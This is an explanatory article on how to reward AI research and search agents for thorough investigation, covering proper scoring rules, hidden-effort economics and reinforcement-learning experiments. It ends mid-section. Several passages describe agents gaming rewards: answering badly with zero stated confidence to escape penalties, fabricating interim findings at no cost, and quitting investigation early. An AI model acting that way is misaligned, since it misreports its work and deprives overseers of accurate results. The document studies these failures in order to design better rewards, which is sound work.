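# Rewarding AI research agents on the final answer or on the investigation behind it

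## What does it mean to reward an AI agent for investigating thoroughly?

AI research agents are language models that search, read and run tests before they answer a question. During training, a program gives each attempt a numerical score, called a reward, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat high-scoring behaviour. The simplest reward depends only on how well the final answer matches the known truth. Developers can also reward the investigation itself, for instance what the agent reports along the way or the evidence it finds. Economists have long studied a similar problem, how to pay experts whose work nobody can watch. More recently, machine-learning researchers have trained agents under both kinds of reward and compared the results.

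One task serves as an example throughout. An agent receives a published paper and must say whether the main result contains a serious flaw. It can reread the methods section, look up the cited studies, or download the data and rerun the analysis. After each check, it can continue or stop and guess. The answer is easy if the agent finds a flaw, but if it finds nothing, it cannot tell whether the paper is sound or it has not looked hard enough.

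Current systems are moderately good at finding errors in papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to models and commercial review tools from the first half of 2026. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. No system caught seven of the errors, all of which were deletions, where Litvak had removed information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matters because a system that called everything flawed would catch every error. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result across eight subject areas, with the best system catching 71.6% of the injected errors.

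Planted errors also give a trainer the ground truth, which is the correct answer used to score the agent. Retractions are another source of ground truth. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) uses 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in their proofs or equations.

### How a search agent learns from rewards

A search agent is a language model that issues queries and reads the results, repeating this before it answers. Older systems retrieved documents once and then wrote their answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search agent as deciding for itself when to search, what to ask and how to use the results, which means it also decides when to stop.

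Reinforcement learning trains these decisions by trial and error. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each training question. A program scores each rollout, and training then updates the model's parameters to make the actions in the better rollouts more likely. Many current methods judge a rollout only against the others for the same question, so its actions become more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below.

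Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a typical set-up in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 14,000 questions with five rollouts each, and gave it a search tool that returned three short Wikipedia passages per query. Their baseline reward depended only on how closely the agent's answer matched the reference answer, so an agent that searched six times earned the same as one that searched once if they gave the same answer.

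An outcome reward depends only on the final answer and the ground truth. A process reward also depends on how a person, a model or a program grades the steps the agent took before that answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual trade-off. Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check answers, but they are sparse and do not identify the step that caused a success or failure. Process rewards give denser feedback, but they take more work to collect and are easier to exploit if the trainer specifies them badly.

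*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. On grade-school mathematics, a model that learned from final answers alone got 23.5% of problems wrong, and a model that learned to imitate human step-by-step solutions got 22.3% wrong. Their reasoning differed more. When the final answer was correct, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions still contained at least one bad step, against 11.4% for the other model, though the raters disagreed a good deal and the ranges around those two figures overlap. Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and that process feedback suits the rest.

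However, a word problem already contains everything the model needs, while an agent looking for a flaw in a paper has to gather information, which may use up some of its resources.

### Effort that nobody can see

Economists call this situation hidden effort, or moral hazard. A principal pays an agent for effort that the principal cannot observe, so the payment can depend only on what the principal does observe. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) studies a case very close to the running example. An analyst searches a company's financial records for a red flag before an acquisition. Each period of work takes effort and may turn up nothing. The client never sees whether the analyst worked or what the analyst found, and learns only later whether the company met its targets. The client can base the reward, between 0 and 1, on that outcome and on what the analyst said.

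Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, describe the same problem with AI agents. The principal sees the quality of the output, but not which model the agent ran or how many tokens (fragments of text) it used. They assume that quality rises with tokens at a diminishing rate. An agent that receives a share of the output's value keeps working until its share of the next small gain no longer covers the cost of more tokens. If the share is too small, the agent spends nothing.

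A made-up example illustrates this for the flaw-finding task. Suppose that half of all papers contain a flaw, that each check finds an existing flaw one time in five and never raises a false alarm, and that the agent's reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With no checks, a guess is right 50% of the time. One check raises that to 60%. After seven checks that find nothing, the chance of a flaw is about 17%, so the answer "sound" would be right 83% of the time. An eighth check would add about 3.5 percentage points. If each check reduces the agent's reward by 0.03, the eighth is just worth making and the ninth is not. Stopping after the eighth is neither dishonest nor irrational, though there is still a 14% chance that the agent has missed a flaw. A trainer who wants twenty checks has to make each check reduce the reward by less, or change the reward in some other way.

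Investigating may not be a burden to a language model at all. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most people dislike work, whereas designers can in principle write an AI agent's reward function so that it has no reason to shirk. During training, the limits on investigation mostly come from the trainer, such as a penalty for each search or a cap on the number of steps. Without them, an extra check never lowers the expected outcome reward of an agent that uses the result sensibly, and most of the incentive problem goes away. But Hadfield and Koh also warn that a reward function is like an incomplete contract, because a designer cannot specify everything in advance and so cannot be sure what the trained agent is optimising.

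*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested how models respond to such costs, using a text game in which an agent can pay to look up a hidden fact that helps another agent. As the price rose from 0.15 to 0.40, the share of cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid fell from 98.9% to 4.4%, roughly as expected from the payoffs. Other models followed the payoffs less closely. In a version with scripted partners, Anthropic's Fable 5 still paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying left it worse off, although it could work out the payoffs. These models had already been trained. During training, updates push a model towards whatever earns more reward, so the economic analysis may fit a model in training better than it fits Fable 5 in this game.

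### Scoring a probability

A yes-or-no answer hides how sure the agent is. The trainer can ask for a probability instead and apply a scoring rule, a formula that turns the reported probability and the realised truth into a reward. A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting maximises the expected reward or, as a guide on the forum LessWrong puts it, if the best strategy is to write down what you actually believe. The standard example is the quadratic score, also known as the Brier score. As a reward it reads:

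reward = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the reported probability that the paper is flawed, and *y* is 1 if it is flawed and 0 if it is sound. (Forecasters usually quote only the squared part, as a penalty, so lower is better.) An agent that puts the chance of a flaw at 25% earns, on average, about 0.81 if it reports 25%, and 0.75 if it rounds down to 0 or hedges at 50%.

Exact-match scoring, which is common in training search agents, gives zero both for a wrong answer and for admitting ignorance. *EchoSpec* (2026) notes that any guess with some chance of matching therefore scores better on average than abstaining.

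A proper scoring rule makes it optimal for an agent to report the belief it already has, but doesn't ensure that the agent will work to improve that belief. Under the Brier score, an agent that never opens the paper and reports 50% scores 0.75 every time. A perfect investigation scores 1, so all that work adds at most 0.25. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, judge a rule by how much the expected score rises with effort. By that measure, the quadratic (Brier) rule can fall far short of the best one.

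### What a richer reward can be

People who want to reward an agent for more than its final answer may want quite different things, and much depends on who writes the record that the trainer rewards.

The trainer can ask for interim reports, which are statements of findings or beliefs that the agent makes before it has finished and that can affect its later reward. In the running example, the agent might report after an hour that it has found nothing in the data tables and puts the chance of a flaw at 30%. The trainer keeps the report and uses it to set the reward once the truth is known. This is still fairly close to an outcome reward, because the trainer judges what the agent said and when, not the work itself. However, an agent that spent the hour idle can file the same report. In Li and Libgober's model, findings can be "arbitrarily fabricated or misrepresented by the agent at no cost",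 so the agent has a reason to report honestly only if its later reward depends on the reports in a way that encourages honesty.

A person or another model can instead grade the steps. Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first serious mistake in each solution. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge agents that write research reports. Each task comes with a rubric, a list of what a good report should contain. When the agent opens a web page, the judge compares the text with what the agent has already gathered for each rubric item, and gives credit only for additional support. The search that led to the page gets credit too. Because this method doesn't need a single correct answer, it can be used on open-ended questions. A grade based on web pages is harder to fake than one based on the agent's reasoning, because the agent writes the reasoning itself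 and can make it look more careful than it was.

The trainer can also use the agent's logs to measure how much of the needed evidence it found. Huang and colleagues broke each training question into sub-questions and recorded which passages answer them. One question asks for the dynasty of the father of Burma's monarch of 1171–1174. An agent whose searches returned the passage on the monarch and the passage on the dynasty, but not the one linking son to father, has an evidence coverage of two thirds. Finding the same passage again doesn't raise the coverage. The agent cannot fabricate this log because the search tool writes it. However, the agent can still retrieve a passage and ignore it, and somebody has to know beforehand which passages matter. For the flawed paper, the trainer could tell from a log that the agent downloaded the data and reran the analysis, but not whether it understood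 the output.

### Two separate reasons to want one

The first reason is that the agent may gain more by stopping early, like the agent above that gave up after eight checks. Li and Libgober also point out that the agent's belief shifts as it works, so a reward that motivates it well at a belief of 50% may motivate it badly at 15%. If the reward too strongly favours the answer that already looks likely, the agent does better to stop and give that answer. A richer scheme could in principle change the reward as the investigation goes on.

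The other reason is that training may fail to reinforce thorough work even when such work tends to score higher. Suppose a paper's flaw is a miscoded variable, and the model makes five rollouts. In one it downloads the data, finds the variable and then misreads the coding. In the other four it skims the abstract. All five wrongly conclude that the paper is sound, so they all score zero. As Huang and colleagues point out, a method that compares rollouts within a group then gets no training signal, so the model learns nothing from the near miss. Learning can also go wrong when the scores differ. Zhu and colleagues note that a good final answer can reinforce useless steps along the way, while a mistake in the final write-up can penalise a useful search. Working out which steps deserve the credit is a research problem known as credit assignment.

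An agent's incentive to stop early is separate from its inability to learn from failed rollouts. An agent with perfect information about how every way of searching affects its expected reward would have nothing left to learn, but it would still stop after eight checks if a ninth lowered that reward. If checks never reduced the reward and the agent lacked this information, it would have no reason to stop early, but it would still learn nothing from the five failed rollouts.

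So a result about one reason does not settle the other. A bonus for finding evidence can speed up training even if the outcome reward gave the agent no reason to be lazy. And training may never find the hard-working behaviour, even if there is a proof that one well-scored final report gives an agent every reason to work.

We also can't tell which problem an agent has from its behaviour alone. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding from the SeekBench benchmark that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of rollouts. This could happen because searches use a lot of resources or because the learning signal is poor. *DoGBench* suggests another explanation, that recognising sufficient evidence is a hard skill.

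### More effort and useful effort

Li and Libgober's client wants as many periods of work as possible because, in their model, every period before the discovery can turn up something and more work always means better information. Real search agents waste a lot of steps. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on 830 difficult questions. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made a median of 33 searches per question and got 38.0% right. The most accurate, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 and got 74.1% right. Across the six agents, the correlation between accuracy and the share of relevant documents found was 0.99. Six agents is a small sample, and they differ in much besides how they search, but the pattern also held between agents on the same question. Those that found the key documents mostly answered correctly,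 and those that missed them almost never did. Failed runs tended to go on long after the agent had stopped finding new evidence.

It therefore helps to reserve the word "effort" for resource-intensive work that could change the answer. *AutoSearch* (2026) applies a similar idea by rewarding the steps up to the point where the agent can first answer correctly and penalising the steps after it. The best number of searches then depends on the question and the agent's ability. *KARL* (2026) has examples of stopping early both when it was right and when it was wrong. Its trained agent often stopped sensibly, once further queries were adding little. In one case, though, it gave up after 13 queries without answering, when the documents it had retrieved contained what it needed and only a calculation remained.

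The kind of work matters as well as the amount. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) had an agent reproduce the calculations in 111 published physics papers. The agent raised 88 substantive concerns, 85 of them only after running a calculation. Reading alone produced such concerns about just two papers. Huang never asked the agent for criticism, so an agent reading specifically for errors would probably have found more, as the systems in Litvak's test did with planted errors. Still, for papers like these, rewarding pages read would have meant rewarding the less useful part of the work.

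## How must a final answer be scored for investigation to pay?

Proper scoring rules all reward honesty, but they differ in how much an agent gains by learning more before it reports. Osband raised this problem in 1989 with a model of a forecaster who can buy more precision at a constant price per unit.

The simplest models allow one investigation. The agent has an initial probability, called its prior, and decides whether to investigate. It then reports its belief. Once the truth is known, the scoring rule sets the reward. The investigation is worth the average reward with it minus the average reward without it.

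### One check under three rules

Suppose 80% of papers are sound and the agent can run a single check, which gives the right verdict 75% of the time on sound and flawed papers alike. Unlike the checks in the earlier example, this one can flag a sound paper. It clears 65% of papers, and a cleared paper is sound with probability 0.60/0.65, or about 92%. It flags the other 35%, and a flagged paper is still sound with probability 0.20/0.35, or about 57%.

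Under the right-or-wrong reward from the earlier example, an agent that skips the check answers "sound" and earns 0.80 on average. If it runs the check, "sound" is still the better answer whatever the result, because even a flagged paper is more likely to be sound than flawed. The average reward stays at 0.80, so the agent gains nothing from the check, even though it provides information about the paper.

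The Brier score does a little better. An agent that reports 80% without checking scores 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84 on average, while one that checks and then reports 92% or 57% averages about 0.868, a gain of 0.028.

Now suppose the agent must bet either "sound" or "flawed" on each paper. A correct "sound" bet earns 0.25, a correct "flawed" bet earns 1, and a wrong bet earns nothing. Without the check, either bet earns 0.20 on average (0.8 × 0.25 or 0.2 × 1). With it, the agent bets "sound" on cleared papers and "flawed" on flagged ones. Its "sound" bets are correct on 60% of all papers and its "flawed" bets on 15%, so it earns 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 on average. The check therefore raises the average reward by 0.10, more than three times as much as under the Brier score. If running the check reduced the reward by 0.03, as in the earlier example, the agent would run it under the betting rule but not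 under the Brier score.

The bet also gives the agent a much lower reward overall, 0.30 compared with 0.868. That doesn't weaken the incentive to check, which depends only on the difference checking makes to the reward.

This is a V-shaped scoring rule. Oddly, the agent bets "flawed" on a paper that is 57% likely to be sound, because the bet shows only whether the agent thinks the paper is more than 80% likely to be sound. The agent can still report a probability as before, and the scoring program can treat anything above 80% as a bet on "sound". The user can then read the probability and ignore the bet.

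### Why the best rule is a bet

Any report the agent could make fixes two payments, one if the paper is sound and one if it is flawed. If the agent believes the paper is sound with probability *p*, its expected reward from that report is

*p* × (payment if sound) + (1 − *p*) × (payment if flawed)

which is a straight line in *p*. Because a proper rule makes honesty optimal, the agent's expected reward, *u*(*p*), runs along the top of all these lines. A curve made this way is convex, which means it can bend upwards but never downwards.

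The check moves the agent from 80% to either 92% or 57%, and the weighted average of those two beliefs is still 80%. So the value of the check is

0.65 × *u*(0.92) + 0.35 × *u*(0.57) − *u*(0.80)

If *u* is straight between 57% and 92%, this comes to zero. Bending within that range makes the check valuable, especially near 80%. Under the right-or-wrong reward, *u* is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, so its only bend is a sharp one at 50%, a belief the agent never holds. The Brier score bends evenly from 0 to 1, so most of its bending is outside the range that matters here. The V-shaped rule has a single sharp bend, exactly at the prior.

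Li and colleagues proved that no other proper rule with rewards between 0 and 1 makes the check worth more. Any convex *u* lies on or below the two straight lines that connect its value at the prior to its values at 0 and 1. Replacing *u* with these lines therefore leaves the reward at the prior unchanged and can raise but never lower the reward at the beliefs the check might produce. The new rule also stays within the limits on the reward, because the slopes at the two ends become gentler.

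What remains is to make the V as sharp as the limits allow. The agent must be indifferent between the two bets at 80%, so a correct "flawed" has to pay four times as much as a correct "sound". The most it can pay is 1, which gives 1 and 0.25. In general, if the prior is *μ* and the agent's later belief is *r*, the best rule makes the investigation worth

E[max(*r* − *μ*, 0)] / max(*μ*, 1 − *μ*)

In the example, this is 0.65 × 0.123 / 0.8, or 0.10. To set the rewards, the trainer needs to know the prior but not how accurate the check is.

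When the prior is 50%, the two bets should earn the same reward, so the best rule is the right-or-wrong reward. A trainer who rewards correct answers on equal numbers of sound and flawed papers is therefore already using the best rule for a single check, as long as the agent can't tell the papers apart before checking.

Economists limit rewards because an employer with an unlimited budget could get any amount of effort by paying more. But a model's trainer isn't spending money, and can multiply the reward by four or reduce the penalty for searching. Either change would make up for the gap between 0.028 and 0.10. Neither would help the right-or-wrong reward in the example, because searching doesn't increase the expected reward there.

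### When the trainer does not know what the agent believes

A kink at 80% helps only if the agent's belief is near 80% when it decides whether to check. After reading the abstracts, the agent might be 95% sure that one paper is sound and undecided about another. The table shows how much a check that is right 75% of the time is worth at three starting beliefs.

| Belief that the paper is sound | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier score | V-shaped rule with its kink at 80% | Best rule for that belief |
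|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.028 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.025 |

The V-shaped rule is excellent at the belief it was built for but useless at the other two, where the check never changes the bet. The Brier score is never the best rule in the table, but the check is always worth something under it. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound: if the best rule makes an investigation worth *c*, the Brier score makes it worth at least *c*². The 50% row meets that bound exactly. They also show that a rule chosen without knowing the prior cannot guarantee more than 32*c*², so the Brier score is within a constant factor of the best such rule, although 32 is a large constant.

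*Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) addresses this uncertainty. The designer knows only a set of possible situations, each with its own prior and kind of evidence, and wants the rule that does best in the worst of them. If the set contains a single situation, the best rule is again V-shaped. If it contains several, the best rule has several straight pieces, and an algorithm can compute it efficiently. The paper also considers agents that already know so much that each new piece of evidence moves their belief only slightly, when the designer doesn't know what that belief is. In that case the quadratic (Brier) rule beats every other smooth rule, because it curves by the same amount everywhere and so the incentive to investigate isn't especially weak at any belief.

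These results depend partly on how the designer limits the reward. Li and colleagues cap the reward in every outcome, while Chen and Yu cap only an honest agent's average reward. Chen and Yu's cap allows the logarithmic score, which gives an agent an infinite penalty if it reports 0% for something that turns out to be true.

Even when the trainer knows the prior, a single agent's belief can drift away from the kink during a long search, so Li and Libgober treat learning over time as a separate problem.

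### Many samples

An agent can usually run more than one check. In 2021, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg modelled an expert who must predict whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow and can flip it today as often as they like, at a fixed cost per flip. In his 2024 thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman gives each proper scoring rule an "incentivization index", which measures the expected error of an expert who flips for as long as it pays, and finds the rule with the lowest index. The analysis covers the limit in which flips become very cheap, so the expert makes many of them.

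Under the Brier score, after *n* flips, one more flip moves the expert's estimate by roughly 1/*n* and is worth roughly *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*², where *p* is the estimated chance of heads. If each flip costs 0.0001, the expert stops after about 50 flips of a nearly fair coin, but after about 30 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. To double the number of flips, the trainer would have to cut the cost per flip by three quarters.

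The logarithmic score bends more sharply near 0 and 1, just enough to cancel the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so the next flip is worth the same whatever the coin's bias. This helps explain why Chen and Yu find the logarithmic score is the best smooth rule for coin flips in the worst case, where the coin may be very lopsided.

### Several questions at once

A review of a paper contains many judgements, for instance on the sampling, the coding of variables and the statistics. Li and colleagues show that the obvious scoring method, averaging the scores for each judgement, can be a very poor choice. They studied the problem because ordinary scoring rules had failed to motivate students grading each other's work.

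Suppose a review covers ten yes-or-no questions, each starting at 50%, and one round of work has a 10% chance of revealing each answer. If the reward is the average of ten right-or-wrong scores, the work raises the expected reward by 0.05. If the agent instead chooses, after doing the work, the one question on which the program will score it, the work raises the expected reward by about 0.33, because there is a 65% chance that the agent has learned at least one answer. Li and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind, with V-shaped bets, always achieves at least an eighth of the best possible incentive.

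However, their model treats the work as a single decision. If the agent could investigate each question separately, it would have no reason to continue after finding its first certain answer. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) lets the agent choose which questions to work on, each requiring its own amount of effort. It recommends two simple rules. One adds up the separate scores and caps the total. The other gives the full reward if the reports pass a threshold and nothing otherwise. The capped sum suits cases where the agent usually succeeds on many questions, so that its total is fairly predictable, and the threshold suits cases where success is patchy. When the agent starts at 50% on each question and work either settles the question completely or not at all, one of these two rules is always within a constant factor of the best rule,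 even if the agent works through the questions one at a time and decides as it goes. All of these results assume that a program can check each answer, which it can't do for free text.

### Agents that dislike risk

The models so far assume that the agent cares only about its average reward. People often prefer a safer reward even if it is lower on average, so a rule that would otherwise encourage honesty can fail. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success. Under the Brier score, an honest report earns about 0.94 if the project succeeds and 0.44 if it fails, or 0.81 on average. A report of 50% earns 0.75 for certain, so a cautious enough analyst will report 50%.

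Liu and Saona adjust the payments for how risk-averse the agent is and find that the best rule still has its kink at the prior. Risk aversion can either raise or lower the value of investigating. In their example, the prior is 50%, a signal is right 75% of the time, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. The signal is worth 0.25 to a risk-neutral agent and 0.263 to a moderately risk-averse one, but its value falls towards zero as risk aversion grows without limit. One explanation is that the signal makes the agent surer of being paid, which a moderately risk-averse agent values, while an extremely risk-averse agent considers only the worst outcome, which is zero with or without the signal.

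Liu and Saona show that, apart from rules that ignore the report, the only rules that encourage honesty at every level of risk aversion give a fixed reward if the answer the agent called more likely is right, and a smaller fixed reward if it isn't. A designer who doesn't know how cautious the agent is, and wants a rule that encourages honesty regardless, is therefore limited to the right-or-wrong reward. Under that reward, the agent gains nothing from the check when 80% of papers are sound.

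Reinforcement learning aims to maximise average reward, so a model in training is closer to the risk-neutral agent. But the training algorithm can transform the reward before the model learns from it, which can do similar damage.

### Training models to state their confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give an answer and a confidence *q* in that answer. The reward was

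reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They proved that the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right, together with its true probability of being right. Some other proper rules would fail here. With a logarithmic penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right would expect to earn about −0.19. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting no confidence in it.

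Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two passages. Each question came with eight passages, and they removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. It was nearly as accurate as a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model. On six other datasets, the errors were 0.21 and 0.46.

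The model had no search tool, so this experiment couldn't show whether the reward encourages investigation, but the formula gives some idea of what to expect. A model that has a probability *p* of being right, and reports that probability, gets an average reward of *p*². In the example with 80% sound papers, the check again adds 0.028 to the average reward, while it adds nothing to a right-or-wrong reward. On hard questions, however, this reward favors investigation less than a right-or-wrong reward does. Work that raises the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to this reward, compared with 0.10 to a right-or-wrong one. Work that raises it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to this reward and 0.10 to the other.

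In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried the same reward on search agents. They trained three small models to answer questions using a search tool over Wikipedia, and compared a standard reward for correct answers with several rewards that also scored confidence. In one of these, confidence adjusts the reward, but a correct answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with calibration error in brackets.

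| Model | Right-or-wrong reward | Damani and colleagues' reward | Reward with separate bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1% (0.53) | 22.3% (0.09) | 45.5% (0.30) |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7% (0.45) | 28.5% (0.12) | 45.5% (0.27) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1% (0.36) | 65.2% (0.22) | 69.3% (0.24) |

For the two smaller models, Damani and colleagues' reward gave excellent calibration but made the answers much less accurate. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to an overlap in the reward, because a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0, the same as a correct answer with no confidence. A model can therefore avoid a penalty by answering badly and reporting no confidence. The flat start of *p*² may be part of the same problem, since a model that is usually wrong gains little by becoming wrong slightly less often. The results roughly fit this explanation. Across three models and three datasets, accuracy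 rose in only one case, the one where the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards was already most accurate. Reducing the weight of the confidence term to a third restored most of the lost accuracy and brought the 3B model back up to 44.5%.

So a reward can be proper and still train a search agent poorly. Xuan and colleagues did not report how many searches the agents made under each reward, so it is unclear whether the 3B model searched less, or searched as much and then gave up on the answer.

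They also found that search makes models overconfident. On Natural Questions, the 3B model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.88 without tools and 0.95 after training with search. On mathematics problems, training with a tool for running code lowered this figure. They suggest that code produces visible errors, while a search returns results whether or not they are relevant. An agent that is wrongly 95% sure may see little reason to check again, so better calibration might lead to more searching where it is needed, but the experiment didn't test this.

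### Forecasting agents

Forecasting suits training on probabilities because events eventually settle every question. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and, in a larger run, another 100,000 generated questions. The reward was the negative squared error of the forecast. When seven forecasts per question were averaged, the best version had a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 new questions (lower is better). OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202, and the market price scored 0.151. The trained model's calibration error was 0.062, against 0.093 for o1.

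They also found that training can undo a proper scoring rule. The common algorithm GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, then divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, and a group contains one forecast of 0% and one of 5%. When the event doesn't happen, the 0% forecast scores slightly higher. When it does happen, the 0% forecast scores lower by a margin about 40 times as large, which makes 5% the better forecast on average. Dividing by the spread makes the two margins equal, so the 0% forecast comes out ahead because it scores higher 95% of the time. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. The scoring rule was the same in both cases, so the problem is with learning rather than incentives.

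*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes instead that extreme forecasts are a likely sign that a model isn't searching and reasoning properly. Turtel and colleagues' result casts doubt on using them to measure effort. Their model couldn't search, because they pasted news headlines into each question, yet a change in the algorithm removed most of the extreme forecasts.

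More recent forecasting agents gather their own evidence. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave three small models 500 new questions a day about events due to resolve by the next day. The agents searched the web and gave a probability, and the program added the reward a day later, when it could find the outcome. Over eight days of training, accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. Each question required at least one search, so an agent could not skip the investigation entirely. The paper reports results for the forecasts but not for the number of searches.

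Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, measured how training changed the amount of searching an agent did. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, with the Brier score as the reward. The agent could search, read pages and look up financial data over at most ten turns, and filters removed anything published after the forecast date. Training cut the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and the number of search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question.

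The trained agent searched less, but it may not have lost any useful investigation. Afifi and colleagues say that it repeats itself less after a search comes back empty or filtered, which would remove wasted steps. It also learned to submit its forecasts. Before training, it failed to submit one on 21% of questions, and each of those attempts earned 0.55, when answering 50% would have earned 0.75. Some of the searches it dropped may have been using up the turns it needed to answer.

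It is also unclear whether the remaining searches helped much. On 265 test questions, the trained agent's Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5. An agent that answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues kept only those on which the market was still undecided, and they hid the market price from the agents. Even so, the better calibration came with fewer searches and with forecasts no more accurate than always answering 50%.

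Afifi and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained on right-or-wrong rewards, so their result can't show how the Brier score affected the amount of searching. To find out, a trainer would have to train the same agent under each reward, with the same tools and search penalty, and count both its total searches and the searches that changed its forecast. The agent in *Do Your Own Research* was already supposed to state an updated probability with each tool call, so the second count should be feasible.

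None of these experiments used a V-shaped rule, and it may be harder to learn from than the theory suggests. With a kink at 80%, reports of 81% and 99% get the same score. A group of rollouts that all bet "sound" would tie and give no training signal, whereas the Brier score would still separate them. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule, under which only the honest report is optimal, barely weakens the incentives. This would restore some differences between rollouts' scores, but those differences would reflect the confidence of each report and not directly the work behind it.

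## When is one scored final report enough to get the most effort?

Most of the scoring rules described so far suit an agent that decides once whether to investigate, but a research agent decides whether to continue after every search, and each search usually changes its belief. The trainer could ask for interim reports and adjust the reward as they come in. Li and Libgober work out when one final report, scored against the truth, gets as much effort as any scheme with interim reports.

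### A search that nobody can watch

In the model, the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a paper is flawed, and the trainer and the agent start with the same prior. In each period up to a deadline, the agent can either run a check, which reduces its payoff by a fixed amount, or do nothing. A check may turn up a red flag, which raises the probability of a flaw, or a green flag, which lowers it. Checks often turn up nothing, and an agent that runs no check always finds nothing. A flag need not be conclusive, but once one has appeared, further checks add no information.

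Only the agent sees any of this, and it can invent or hide flags at no cost. The reward is between 0 and 1 and can depend in any way on the agent's messages and the ground truth. The agent's payoff is the reward minus the cost of its checks.

Li and Libgober measure effort by how many checks the agent will make if it keeps finding nothing. They prove that an agent never loses by doing its checks as early as possible, because it can always pretend that it did them later. The number of checks therefore determines how much the agent learns.

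The agent's belief after searching and finding nothing is its no-news belief. It follows from Bayes' rule:

*μ*ₜ = *μ*ₜ₋₁(1 − *λ*₁) / [*μ*ₜ₋₁(1 − *λ*₁) + (1 − *μ*ₜ₋₁)(1 − *λ*₀)]

Here *μ*ₜ is the probability of a flaw after *t* fruitless checks, *λ*₁ is the chance that a check turns up a flag of either colour if the paper is flawed, and *λ*₀ is the same chance if the paper is sound. In the flaw-finding example, *λ*₁ is 0.2 and *λ*₀ is 0. An agent that initially puts the probability of a flaw at 50% lowers it to 44% after one fruitless check, 25% after five and 6% after twelve.

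The question is whether some scoring rule, applied to a single final report, can get as many checks as any scheme could with any reports at any time.

The comparison covers only what the agent chooses to report. If the trainer can read the search tool's log, the work is no longer fully hidden, so a theorem about this model doesn't rule out a benefit from rewarding the agent for the passages it retrieved.

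### What interim reports could add

With only a final report, the agent can wait until the end and give whichever report earns the highest reward. Interim reports let the trainer withdraw options along the way. For example, the trainer could reward a green flag more if the agent reports it in the first hour. An agent can delay reporting an early find, but it can't report a find before making it. Li and Libgober show that every scheme in their model is equivalent to letting the agent choose once from a list of options that shrinks over time. Each option fixes one reward for a flawed paper and one for a sound paper.

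The trainer has a reason to want this flexibility, because as the agent becomes surer of one answer, the V-shaped rule that best motivates the next check gives a smaller reward for that answer. But a change that helps at one moment can do harm at another, because the agent anticipates it. The agent can idle if the reward for claiming a flaw is about to rise, or claim a flaw immediately if that reward is about to fall.

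### A ceiling on effort

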